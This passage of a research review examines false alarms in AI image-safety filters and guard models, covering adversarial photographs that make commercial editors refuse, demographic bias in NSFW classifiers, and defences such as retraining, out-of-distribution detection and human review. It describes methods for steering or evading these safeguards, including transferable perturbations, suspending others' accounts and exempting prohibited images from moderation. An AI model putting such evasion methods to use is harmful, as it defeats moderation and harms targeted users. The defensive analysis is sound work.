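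The study can't say how much worse the attack is than the guards' ordinary error rate. Unaltered photographs triggered the guards at most 0.4% of the time, which looks like an impressively low rate of false positives. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that the design produced this number. Shi and colleagues kept only photographs that a guard had already passed as safe, and they replaced any request that caused a false alarm on an unaltered photograph. Zhang and colleagues accept this as the right choice for isolating the effect of the attack, but they warn against reading the number as evidence that deployed guards rarely overblock. In their own tests, a text-only guard called WildGuard blocked about 78% of harmless requests that somebody had selected for looking harmful, although the text-only version of Llama Guard 3 blocked only about 10%. (They draw no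 ratio between such rates and the 0.4%, since one concerns text and the other photographs.)

The filter probably affects the attack's success rate too, because it removed the borderline photographs, which would presumably have been the easiest to turn into false alarms.

### Altered photographs that editors refuse

Someone might also want a false alarm for their own protection. Commercial image editors let anyone upload a stranger's photograph and change it. Older protection methods altered photographs so that one particular editing model would produce a bad result. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the editor refuse the photograph. The large commercial editors check uploads against a content policy and refuse any that fail, whatever the instruction.

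The researchers couldn't see inside those checks, so they used eight open models, most of them relatives of CLIP and one an open moderation model. They searched for a small change that would move the photograph closer to sexually explicit content in all eight. The search covered the whole picture and random patches of it, and it cropped, blurred and compressed the picture at random, much as White simulated misaligned ink. One large picture took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

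The researchers tested 148 pictures on three editors, with changes of up to 16 levels. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 refused all of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image refused 88.5%, and xAI's Grok Imagine refused 94.0%. Another AI model judged that four older protection methods spoiled between 2.0% and 14.2% of the edits.

In a fifth comparison, the researchers searched for images that scored high on OpenAI's public moderation endpoint, using only its scores as a guide. OpenAI's image editor refused 4.1% of the resulting pictures, Grok refused 0.7%, and Gemini refused none. A high score on one of a company's moderation services is evidently a poor predictor of what another of its services will do. The low rates also serve as a rough control, because they show that the editors don't often refuse such pictures anyway.

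The effect depends strongly on the size of the change. The table gives the refusal rates for the 48 pictures of people.

| Largest change to a pixel value | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 7.1% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| 4 levels | 50.0% | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| 8 levels | 89.6% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| 16 levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 16 levels, the editors refused every picture of a person. If that also held in the main experiment, Gemini refused only about 83 of the other 100 pictures. Photographs of people may be easier to push into the sexual category, or editors may be stricter when asked to put a person in a new setting, as the test instruction did.

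Refusal rates also depend on the kind of content. When the search targeted graphic violence, Gemini refused only 27.1% of the same 48 pictures and GPT-Image refused 72.9%, while Grok still refused 95.8%.

Nasery and colleagues found visible artefacts at the larger settings, which casts doubt on Shi and colleagues' claim that changes of 16 levels are imperceptible. Anyone with a similar set of open models can largely undo the protection, after which the image-editing models refused only 6% to 11% of the pictures. People who run an editing model on their own computer can avoid the check altogether. Grok's refusal rate fluctuated between early and mid-June 2026, so the researchers repeated all their experiments on 10 June. They counted any refusal as a success, including refusals that may have come after the model had produced a picture, so the experiment doesn't show which component triggered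 the refusal.

A social network's upload filter might not react in the same way as an image-editing service's. Nasery and colleagues argue that editing companies tolerate refusals because a harmful picture could land them in court. A social network loses posts and annoys users with each false alarm, so it may set a higher threshold for flagging images.

Shi and colleagues found transfer rates below 4%, but they searched on a single guard and weren't trying to fool the others. Nasery and colleagues searched on many models at once and found rates above 88%. With changes of 8 levels, searching on eight models instead of four raised Grok's refusal rate from 52.1% to 75.0%. Scoring patches as well as the whole picture had a larger effect, since the rate was 16.7% without the patches. Keeping a filter's weights secret therefore protects it less than Shi and colleagues' transfer results suggest,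 at least against altered photographs.

### Normal to a person, strange to the model

The altered photographs look normal because each pixel changes only slightly, but many small changes that push the same way can still have a large effect inside the model.

In their artwork experiment, Freiberger and colleagues altered a photograph by up to 15 levels. A person can still recognise it, but its similarity to the original inside CLIP was only 0.29, an angle of about 73 degrees. CLIP gives about the same similarity to a photograph and a fitting caption. Two unrelated photographs probably have a higher similarity, because CLIP's image representations lie in a narrow cone, though Freiberger and colleagues don't report that comparison.

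A photograph can therefore look natural and still be off-manifold inside the model. Its representation may lie among those of real unsafe pictures, or in a region that no real photograph reaches. In Shi and colleagues' two-dimensional map of Llama Guard's representations, the altered photographs appear near the unsafe pictures and spread out among them. Maps of this kind keep neighbours together but distort distances, so the altered photographs could still lie a little to one side. Freiberger and colleagues' photograph matched the titles with similarities of 0.45 to 0.49, far above the 0.3 or so of a real picture, so its representation must have been in a region that real pictures don't reach. A system that looks for unusual representations could catch that photograph, but would probably miss one whose representation lies among those of real unsafe pictures.

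Both newer studies succeeded with smaller changes than the ten-caption search needed. At 8 levels, Shi and colleagues succeeded at least 70% of the time when aiming at unsafe content in general. Nasery and colleagues succeeded at least 75% of the time when aiming at sexual content with pictures of people.

### Ordinary mistakes

The third source of false alarms is ordinary mistakes, which no one sets out to cause. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested NSFW-CNN (a convolutional network with five categories), LAION's detector and Stable Diffusion's filter on photographs that should all have been safe. A score above 0.7 from NSFW-CNN or LAION's detector counted as a flag.

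The photographs of people came from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which a program gathered from the web. A control set contained 11,685 pictures without people. The table shows the percentage of pictures each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | No people | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men | GCC, women | GCC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 0.21 |
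| LAION's detector | 0.01 | 5.12 | 0.80 | 18.53 | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 5.55 | 4.11 |

(For NSFW-CNN on the control set, the paper prints 0.397%, but it also reports 10 flagged pictures out of 11,685, which is 0.09%.)

LAION's detector flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people and nearly a fifth of the GCC pictures of women. The women were mostly doing ordinary things, such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. The detector flagged few men, and many of them had features that people associate with women. To see which parts of a picture mattered, the researchers covered random areas and recorded how the score changed. The detector responded mainly to faces, and in one picture it responded to a woman's face although the man next to her had much more bare skin.

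Stable Diffusion's filter mistakenly flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, which the other two classifiers did not. Presumably some of its stored concepts lie close to those shapes. Ordinary mistakes can therefore be specific to one model, as fooling images can, although all three classifiers flagged women more often than men.

All three also flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people more often than pictures of darker-skinned people, but this comparison is less reliable because there were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The results for age are hard to use because the text and the table are inconsistent about which group LAION's detector flagged most.

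Some of the GCC flags may not be clear errors. The researchers assume that the whole collection is safe, but say its loose collection method may have let in more suggestive pictures. That can't explain the gap on MSCOCO, where the detector still flagged women more than six times as often as men. The researchers didn't measure missed detections, so the study doesn't show whether a classifier with few false alarms is accurate or just lenient.

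Pictures from an image generator also belong here, if nobody optimised them against a filter. Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on 10,146 labelled pictures, about half of them AI-generated, and scored them with

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the unsafe pictures that the classifier flagged, FP the false positives and FN the unsafe pictures that it missed. A perfect classifier scores 1. For sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.833 on real pictures and 0.727 on generated ones. LAION's detector fell from 0.783 to 0.678 and NudeNet from 0.650 to 0.596. A classifier called MultiHeaded, which had learned from generated pictures, went the other way, from 0.692 to 0.815. Classifiers evidently do worse on kinds of pictures that were missing from their training data.

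This doesn't show that generated pictures cause more false alarms, because F1 falls just as much when a classifier misses an unsafe picture. The two features the researchers singled out, a painted style and a grid of small pictures, both led classifiers to miss unsafe content. Qu and colleagues give separate false-positive rates only for hateful content, where Q16 flagged 16.6% of the safe pictures and GPT-4V flagged 42.5%. Those pictures came from searches for unsafe keywords, so many were probably borderline, and the rates for ordinary uploads should be much lower.

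Generated pictures were also easier to turn into adversarial examples. When the researchers changed pixel values by up to 1% of their range, most classifiers did worse on generated pictures than on real ones.

### How many flags are wrong?

Ordinary mistakes dominate because there are so many ordinary pictures. Suppose a platform receives 100 million pictures a day, of which 0.5% break its rules. Its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

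- Of the 500,000 violating pictures, it flags 450,000.
- Of the 99.5 million harmless pictures, it flags 99,500.

About 18% of the flags are wrong, although the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless picture in a thousand. If only 0.05% of the pictures broke the rules, the same classifier would produce 45,000 correct flags and 99,950 wrong ones, so more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

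The false alarm rate depends as much on the kind of picture as on the classifier. LAION's detector flagged 2.14% of the MSCOCO photographs of people. At that rate, the platform would wrongly flag about 2.1 million pictures a day, and only about 17% of its flags would be correct. At the detector's rate for pictures without people, it would wrongly flag around 8,500 a day.

Large platforms publish few comparable figures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and Meta removed less than 1% for breaking its rules and less than 0.1% by mistake. Meta estimates this by checking a sample of its removals, and notes that even a small drop in precision (the share of removals that are correct) can mean many mistakes. *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Particle.news' summary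 of the same report, gives a precision above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, with more than 36.5 million and 16.2 million wrong removals respectively, or about 570,000 a day in total.

These figures cover text and video as well as pictures, and all of Meta's rules, so they aren't the error rate of an image classifier. They may also be out of date, since Meta has begun to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But they allow a rough comparison, and a few hundred fooling images would make no visible difference to a total of 570,000 mistakes a day.

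### When a few images matter

A small number of images can still do harm if they all affect the same person, team or service. Synthetic images, altered photographs and ordinary mistakes differ in how likely this is.

| | Fooling images | Altered photographs | Ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights or detailed scores | Weights in Shi and colleagues' attack, only open models in Nasery and colleagues' | None |
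| What a person sees | Static, patterns or abstract shapes | A normal photograph, sometimes with faint artefacts | A normal photograph |
| Success on other models | Often poor, apart from White's selected prints | 0.7% to 3.7% from one guard, 88.5% to 100% from eight open models to commercial editors | Some mistakes shared, others specific to one model |
| Likely harm | Extra work for reviewers | Blocked requests, flags on other people's accounts | Many wrong removals, unevenly spread |

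An attacker could use altered photographs to get someone else's account suspended. Suppose a platform suspends an account after three flagged pictures. Someone who posts 100 harmless photographs has about a 0.015% chance of suspension if each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If the same person also posts five altered photographs that each have an 80% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of suspension rises to 94%. The attacker has to get the victim to post them, which is plausible for a holiday snapshot or a club logo but much less plausible for a picture of static. A print like White's is somewhere in between, because people do post abstract art.

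Ordinary mistakes can be almost as bad for some people. At the rates that Leu and colleagues found for LAION's detector on MSCOCO, a woman who posts 100 pictures of herself would have about an 89% chance of at least three false alarms, and a man about 5%. (This treats the mistakes as independent, whereas pictures of one person probably succeed or fail together, so some women would get many flags and others none.)

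An attacker could flood reviewers with fooling images using far less computing than altered photographs would take. The imaginary platform flags 549,500 pictures a day. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each and worked seven hours a day, it would need about 650 of them. Adding a tenth to the queue, or about 55,000 pictures, would tie up another 65. Altering that many photographs at 15 minutes each would take nearly 14,000 hours of computing. SPOOF made 1,000 fooling images for ViT-B/16 in about 100 minutes, albeit on a faster processor, so 55,000 would take about 92 hours. But a reviewer can dismiss a black picture with coloured dots in much less than 30 seconds, and a platform can spot thousands of similar ones. A platform that sends reviewers only pictures with uncertain scores, as Amazon's guidance suggests, would never show them the high-scoring ones. This would protect reviewers from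 a flood, but it would also leave nobody to correct the mistakes.

For denying service, the number of images matters less than the number of people who use them. If 10,000 people attach the same altered stock photograph to their requests and the guard rejects 80% of them, that one picture blocks 8,000 requests. A fooling image would work poorly because few people would choose it. An ordinary mistake on a popular photograph would have the same effect as an altered one, but the service would probably notice the complaints and make an exception for it. An attacker could spread the damage over many different photographs so that no single one stood out.

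The protective use has a similar side effect, which Nasery and colleagues didn't test. Their method moves a personal photograph towards sexually explicit content in several models, and the owner then posts it online. If the social network's filter is built on a similar model, it might flag the owner's portrait as pornography. Uploading protected and unprotected copies of the same photographs to a few platforms would show how often this happens.

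## What reduces these false positives, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on fooling images labeled as such. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class to ImageNet, filled it with 9,000 images evolved with pattern networks (CPPNs) to fool AlexNet, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset for about ten days. When they evolved images against the new network, its median confidence in them was 11.7%, compared with 88.1% for the original network. The two networks had the same error rate on ordinary photographs (42.6%).

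The most important test of a defence is to run the search again with the defence in place. Researchers call this an adaptive test, because the attacker knows about the defence and searches for images that get past it. A defence that stops only old images is of little use, because SPOOF can make 1,000 new ones in under two hours.

In a nudity filter, an extra class for fooling images would add a third term to the softmax denominator. With two outputs, an image with logits of 4 for explicit and −2 for safe gets an explicit score of 0.998. If the fooling class has a logit of 5, the explicit score drops to 0.27.

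The same retraining failed on handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to the 60,000 digits, retrained the network, evolved new images against it, added 1,000 of those, and repeated this until they had 15 networks. The median confidence in the new fooling images dipped to 72.5% on the fourth network and 76.1% on the seventh, but it was 99.15% on the fifteenth, although fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. If so, the defence should work worst for a platform whose users upload many logos, diagrams and cartoons.

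The retrained ImageNet network also rejected pictures that people can recognise. It put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images in the fooling class, though people had bred and named them. The network had learned the style of CPPN images in general, which helps explain why new ones rarely fooled it.

### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on three networks, with 12,000 fooling images for each, but retrained only the final layer. The table gives the median percentage confidence in the target class before and after retraining.

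| Network | Pattern networks | Raw pixels | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 → 83.97 | 99.91 → 99.72 | 96.85 → 97.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 → 60.05 | 79.51 → 2.60 | 98.02 → 99.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 → 75.42 | 99.49 → 99.95 | 99.61 → 99.99 |

Only raw-pixel evolution on ResNet-50 became much less effective after retraining, and its mean was still 16.06%, so some classes remained easy to fool. The SPOOF figures from before and after retraining aren't directly comparable, because the researchers allowed 50,000 queries per class before and 150,000 after. They report that retraining delays SPOOF but doesn't stop it.

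The final layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract. Retraining it adds one more weighted sum and adjusts the others, but a strange image still produces the same features as before. The search only has to find features that raise the target class without raising the fooling class, and the frozen layers evidently still supply plenty. Static may be the exception on ResNet-50 because one patch of static gives that network much the same features as another, so that a single extra class can catch most of it. (That is a guess. Gupta and colleagues offer no explanation for the exception.)

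AlexNet allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of retraining, since both teams attacked it with pattern networks and retrained it on about 10,000 fooling images. Retraining the whole network cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, while retraining only the last layer cut it from 90.81% to 83.97%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but they have shown this only for the last layer. The next experiment would be to test SPOOF against a fully retrained network.

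Some evidence from CLIP suggests that deeper retraining may not be enough either. Freiberger and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model for one pass through ImageNet, adding a noise image and a fooling image to every batch and pairing both with an "off-manifold" label. They kept updating the fooling image as the model changed. Afterwards, noise and the original fooling image scored well below real photographs, but a newly made fooling image scored about as high as the photographs.

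### Moving CLIP's images and captions closer together

The same team had more success with the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. They took the average embedding of ImageNet's training photographs and the average embedding of its labels, and called the difference Δ. Then they moved every embedding along it:

image′ = image − λΔ, text′ = text + λΔ

Setting λ to 0.5 would make the two averages equal. The researchers chose 0.25, which halves the distance between them, to keep the model's accuracy as close to the original as possible. The table shows the share of real photographs in the 25 targeted classes that scored lower than a single synthetic image.

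| Search method | Old image, original CLIP | Old image, shifted CLIP | New image, shifted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Photograph changed by up to 15 levels | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Search in a generator's latent space | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The last column shows the results of the adaptive test. An image that outscores 63.2% of real photographs is still a successful fooling image by most standards, though a weaker one than before. Half of the gap remains at this setting, and the new images may be exploiting it.

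The shift needs no retraining and adds only one subtraction per picture. But it changes every similarity score, so a platform would have to set all its thresholds again. It should help most with filters like Stable Diffusion's, which compare a picture with fixed concepts, and would do nothing for LAION's detector.

### A detector in front of the filter

Freiberger and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate network, the standard convolutional model VGG19, to recognise tampered pictures. They trained it on tens of thousands of ImageNet photographs, each altered to match 25 classes in a small CLIP model, and an equal number of untouched photographs. It correctly classified 99.01% of 10,000 test images.

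All the altered images came from one search method with one set of limits, and the detector learned the visible traces that this method leaves. Abstract prints and black canvases with coloured dots lack these traces, and they don't resemble the untouched photographs either. The detector can only label an image as altered or untouched, and the 99.01% figure does not measure which label it would give these images. An attacker could also add the detector's output to the search objective, which the team did not test.

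*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a more demanding design. It builds the detector from images made by one attack and tests it on images made by another, and it also trains and tests on different photograph collections. It sets the threshold to target a 2% false positive rate on clean images.

Even 2% is a lot on a large platform. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million daily uploads on the imaginary platform from earlier are altered. A detector that is right 99% of the time on both altered and unaltered pictures would catch 990 of the altered ones and wrongly flag about a million unaltered ones. It makes more sense to run the detector only on pictures that the nudity classifier has already flagged. But the detector would still mistake about 4,500 of the 450,000 correctly flagged pictures a day for altered ones, and if the platform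 released those, real violations would get through.

### Looking for images unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors score each image by how closely it resembles the classifier's training data and reject those that score too low, rather than looking for traces of a particular attack. The usual measure of their performance is AUROC, the chance that a random ordinary image scores higher than a random odd one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

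The simplest detector treats low confidence from the classifier as a sign that an image is unusual. This fails against fooling images, because a search for images that get high confidence is also an attack on the detector. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with images from other datasets, changing pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255 to make the images look ordinary to the detector. The AUROC of the confidence score fell to 3.76%, which means the detector almost always rated an image from another dataset as more ordinary than one from CIFAR-10.

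The paper's own detector, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an image, scores each, and takes the median. If the median is high and the scores barely vary, it adds a bonus, on the theory that a classifier's scores vary less on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Under the same attack, the versions of ROSS reached between 51% and 59%, which is a large improvement but still close to chance.

More noise buys more resistance and costs accuracy on pictures that nobody has attacked. For one version the figures were:

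| Noise level | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack of up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 18.94% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 50.46% |

Stoica and colleagues found that adaptive attacks on ROSS itself, with changes of up to 4 levels, were slightly less effective than attacks on the underlying score, so their main figures probably don't overstate how well ROSS works. But those attacks make only small changes to an existing picture. White's program kept only designs whose scores held up under misaligned ink, changed lighting and a tilted viewpoint. The scores of such prints may well be stable under noise too, and ROSS would then treat the prints as ordinary images because of that stability.

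Energy is a better score than confidence because it adds up the evidence for all the classes instead of comparing them. Leaving out the conventional minus sign, it is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. An image with logits of 4 and −2 and one with logits of −1 and −7 both get a confidence of 0.998 for explicit content. Their energies by this formula are 4.0 and −1.0, so a detector could reject the second image for having little evidence for either class. It would not reject an image with logits of 12 and 5, whose energy is 12.0.

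*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with two other signals: how close the classifier is to changing its decision, and whether its prediction stays the same after the image is mirrored and slightly cropped. Gursoy and Mansard had found that single-signal detectors do no better than chance on some networks, and not always the same ones. On four ImageNet networks, the combination had a higher average AUROC on altered photographs than any of 15 existing detectors. However, the attacks in that comparison targeted only the classifier, so the result doesn't show how well TriScore would perform against an attacker who targeted both the classifier and the detector.

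### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues argue that no adjustment of the finished scores can solve the problem for ReLU networks. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides all the logits by a constant before softmax. If the gap between two logits can grow without limit, dividing it by 10 only means that the input has to go further out. Their remedy is to change the training:

loss = ordinary loss on photographs + λ · average over noise images Z of max log p(k | u), for all u within 0.3 of Z and all classes k

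The second term penalizes high confidence on noise. At each training step, a short search looks for the image near the noise image on which the network is most confident, and training lowers its confidence on that image. This method is called ACET. A simpler version, CEDA, leaves out the search. The table gives the average confidence of the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
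|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs of 100 other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Altered CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

ACET passes an adaptive test that CEDA fails. The search ran for 200 steps in that test, compared with 40 in training. ACET also loses little accuracy for a defence. Errors on ordinary photographs did not rise on CIFAR-10 and rose by at most about a quarter of a point on the other datasets.

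The training protects against the kind of noise the network saw, and it is unclear how far that protection extends to other kinds. When the researchers repeated their test with brightened and clipped noise, the CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence to 3.4% of the images, down from 99.9% of them with ordinary training. For the network trained on house numbers, the share was still 50.2%. The researchers did not test repeated patterns or sparse dots. The training also did not help with odd images that look like ordinary ones, as the photographs in the fourth row show.

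Later work has looked for guarantees instead of tests. Gursoy and Mansard point to 2022 research by Meinke and colleagues on certified detection, which proves how a detector behaves under any change to an image up to a given size. Each proof covers only images close to a particular starting image, so a fooling image may lie outside every region that has been checked.

A two-output nudity filter is most uncertain when it scores an image 0.5. A platform that blocks at 0.9 would let that image through, and one that follows Amazon's advice on low-confidence predictions would send it to a human reviewer, either of which is better than blocking it automatically.

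### Adversarial training and generative classifiers

Adversarial training applies the same idea to photographs. Before each training step, a search alters the photograph within a small limit to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network then learns the correct label for the altered version. This is the best-tested defence against such alterations, and one of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared classified 71% of altered photographs correctly.

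Adversarially trained networks have smaller class regions, but searches starting from noise still almost always found images that fooled them. These networks are also typically only 60% to 70% confident on real photographs. A nudity filter with similar confidence would miss most nudity at a threshold of 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would let the filter catch that nudity, but would also make fooling images easier to produce.

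Generative classifiers could provide a more fundamental fix because they can estimate how probable an image is, as well as which label fits it best. Diffusion models, the technology behind most image generators, can be used as generative classifiers. The program adds noise to an image, has the model remove it once with the caption "explicit" and once with "harmless", and chooses the caption that gave the better reconstruction. But this only compares the two captions with each other, much as softmax compares two logits. If the image is a patch of static, both reconstructions may be terrible, and the program will still choose one of the captions. To avoid this problem, the classifier has to reject images that it reconstructs badly under both captions.

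It is unclear whether such a rejection rule would hold up. In experiments by Golan and colleagues, a generative model judged unusual images of digits much as people did. But altered digits easily fooled the generative model that Goodfellow and colleagues tested, and such models can rate unrelated images as highly probable. A fair test would search for images that both get the wrong label and pass the rejection rule. The method is also slow. If it averages over 50 noise levels, comparing two captions takes 100 runs of a large network per picture, while open_nsfw takes one run of a small network.

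### A "not recognisable" outcome

None of these defences is good enough to decide alone, so a lot depends on how the platform handles images its software can't classify. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists rejection, human review and adapting the model as the usual options for unfamiliar inputs. To use any of these, a moderation system would need a third outcome besides "allowed" and "prohibited".

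The extra work for reviewers depends on how many ordinary pictures are sent to them. On ImageNet, Stoica and colleagues set their detector's threshold so that 95% of ordinary photographs passed. The detector still accepted 48.6% of the odd images on average, ranging from 29.6% for nature photographs to 76.9% for the hardest collection. On the imaginary platform, the 5% of ordinary photographs that did not pass would come to about 5 million pictures a day. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take nearly 6,000 reviewers, nine times as many as are needed to check the flagged images.

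Some kinds of pictures would also be rejected more often than others. Qu and colleagues found that AI-generated images cluster apart from real ones, so a detector trained on photographs might reject many of them. A platform that removed everything its software found unrecognisable would also remove art, including prizewinning work. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of their fooling images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming's art museum, which accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. The images were accepted and won an award.

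Letting unrecognisable pictures through unchecked is worse. Stoica and colleagues also tested the opposite attack, which alters an ordinary picture until the detector classes it as unrecognisable. When the detector used the plain confidence score, changes of up to 8 levels cut its AUROC to 27.89%. Anyone could use this attack to exempt a prohibited photograph from moderation. Platforms should therefore hold back unrecognisable pictures, or limit who sees them, until somebody has looked, without counting them against the account.

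### Requiring two models to agree

A platform can also act only when two different classifiers flag an image. This would stop many images made to fool a single model, since only about a fifth of evolved images kept their label on a different architecture. It would not stop images made to fool both classifiers, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with their three-network search.

Requiring agreement has a bigger effect on ordinary mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless pictures, and their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring both to agree would cut wrong flags from 99,500 a day to about 100, but would let through 95,000 violations a day instead of 50,000. Real classifiers share mistakes, so the actual reduction in wrong flags would be much smaller. For example, all three classifiers that Leu and colleagues tested flagged women more often than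 men. Fewer additional violations would get through too, because models that make the same mistakes also tend to catch the same violations.

Sending disagreements to human reviewers avoids most of that loss. Under the same assumptions, about 289,000 pictures a day would get only one of the two flags, enough to occupy about 340 reviewers. The platform would then remove 405,000 violations automatically, and reviewers would see another 90,000.

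### Review before a penalty, and appeal

Human review is most valuable just before an account is penalized, because a few deliberate false alarms do the most harm there. In the earlier example, five altered photographs gave an innocent user a 94% chance of losing the account. If a reviewer checks each flagged picture before it counts toward a penalty, and clears harmless ones 95% of the time, the chance drops below 0.1%. Few pictures reach this stage, so checking them takes much less work than reviewing every removal.

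Reviewers should see the picture without the classifier's verdict. People see more in an ambiguous picture once they have a hint, so a reviewer who knows that the classifier reported nudity may see some in an abstract print. A platform that sends reviewers only images with uncertain scores could add a random sample of its most confident flags. Reviewers would then see some fooling images, and the platform could estimate how often its most confident flags are wrong.

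Appeals correct mistakes that review misses, but only if the user knows about the removal and objects. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 required all but small platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and barred them from deciding those complaints by software alone. Successful appeals also give the platform confirmed mistakes to train on, although these come from the users most willing to object. Appeals don't help someone whose request a guard model refuses mid-conversation. That person probably rewords the request or gives up without learning that the image was the cause.
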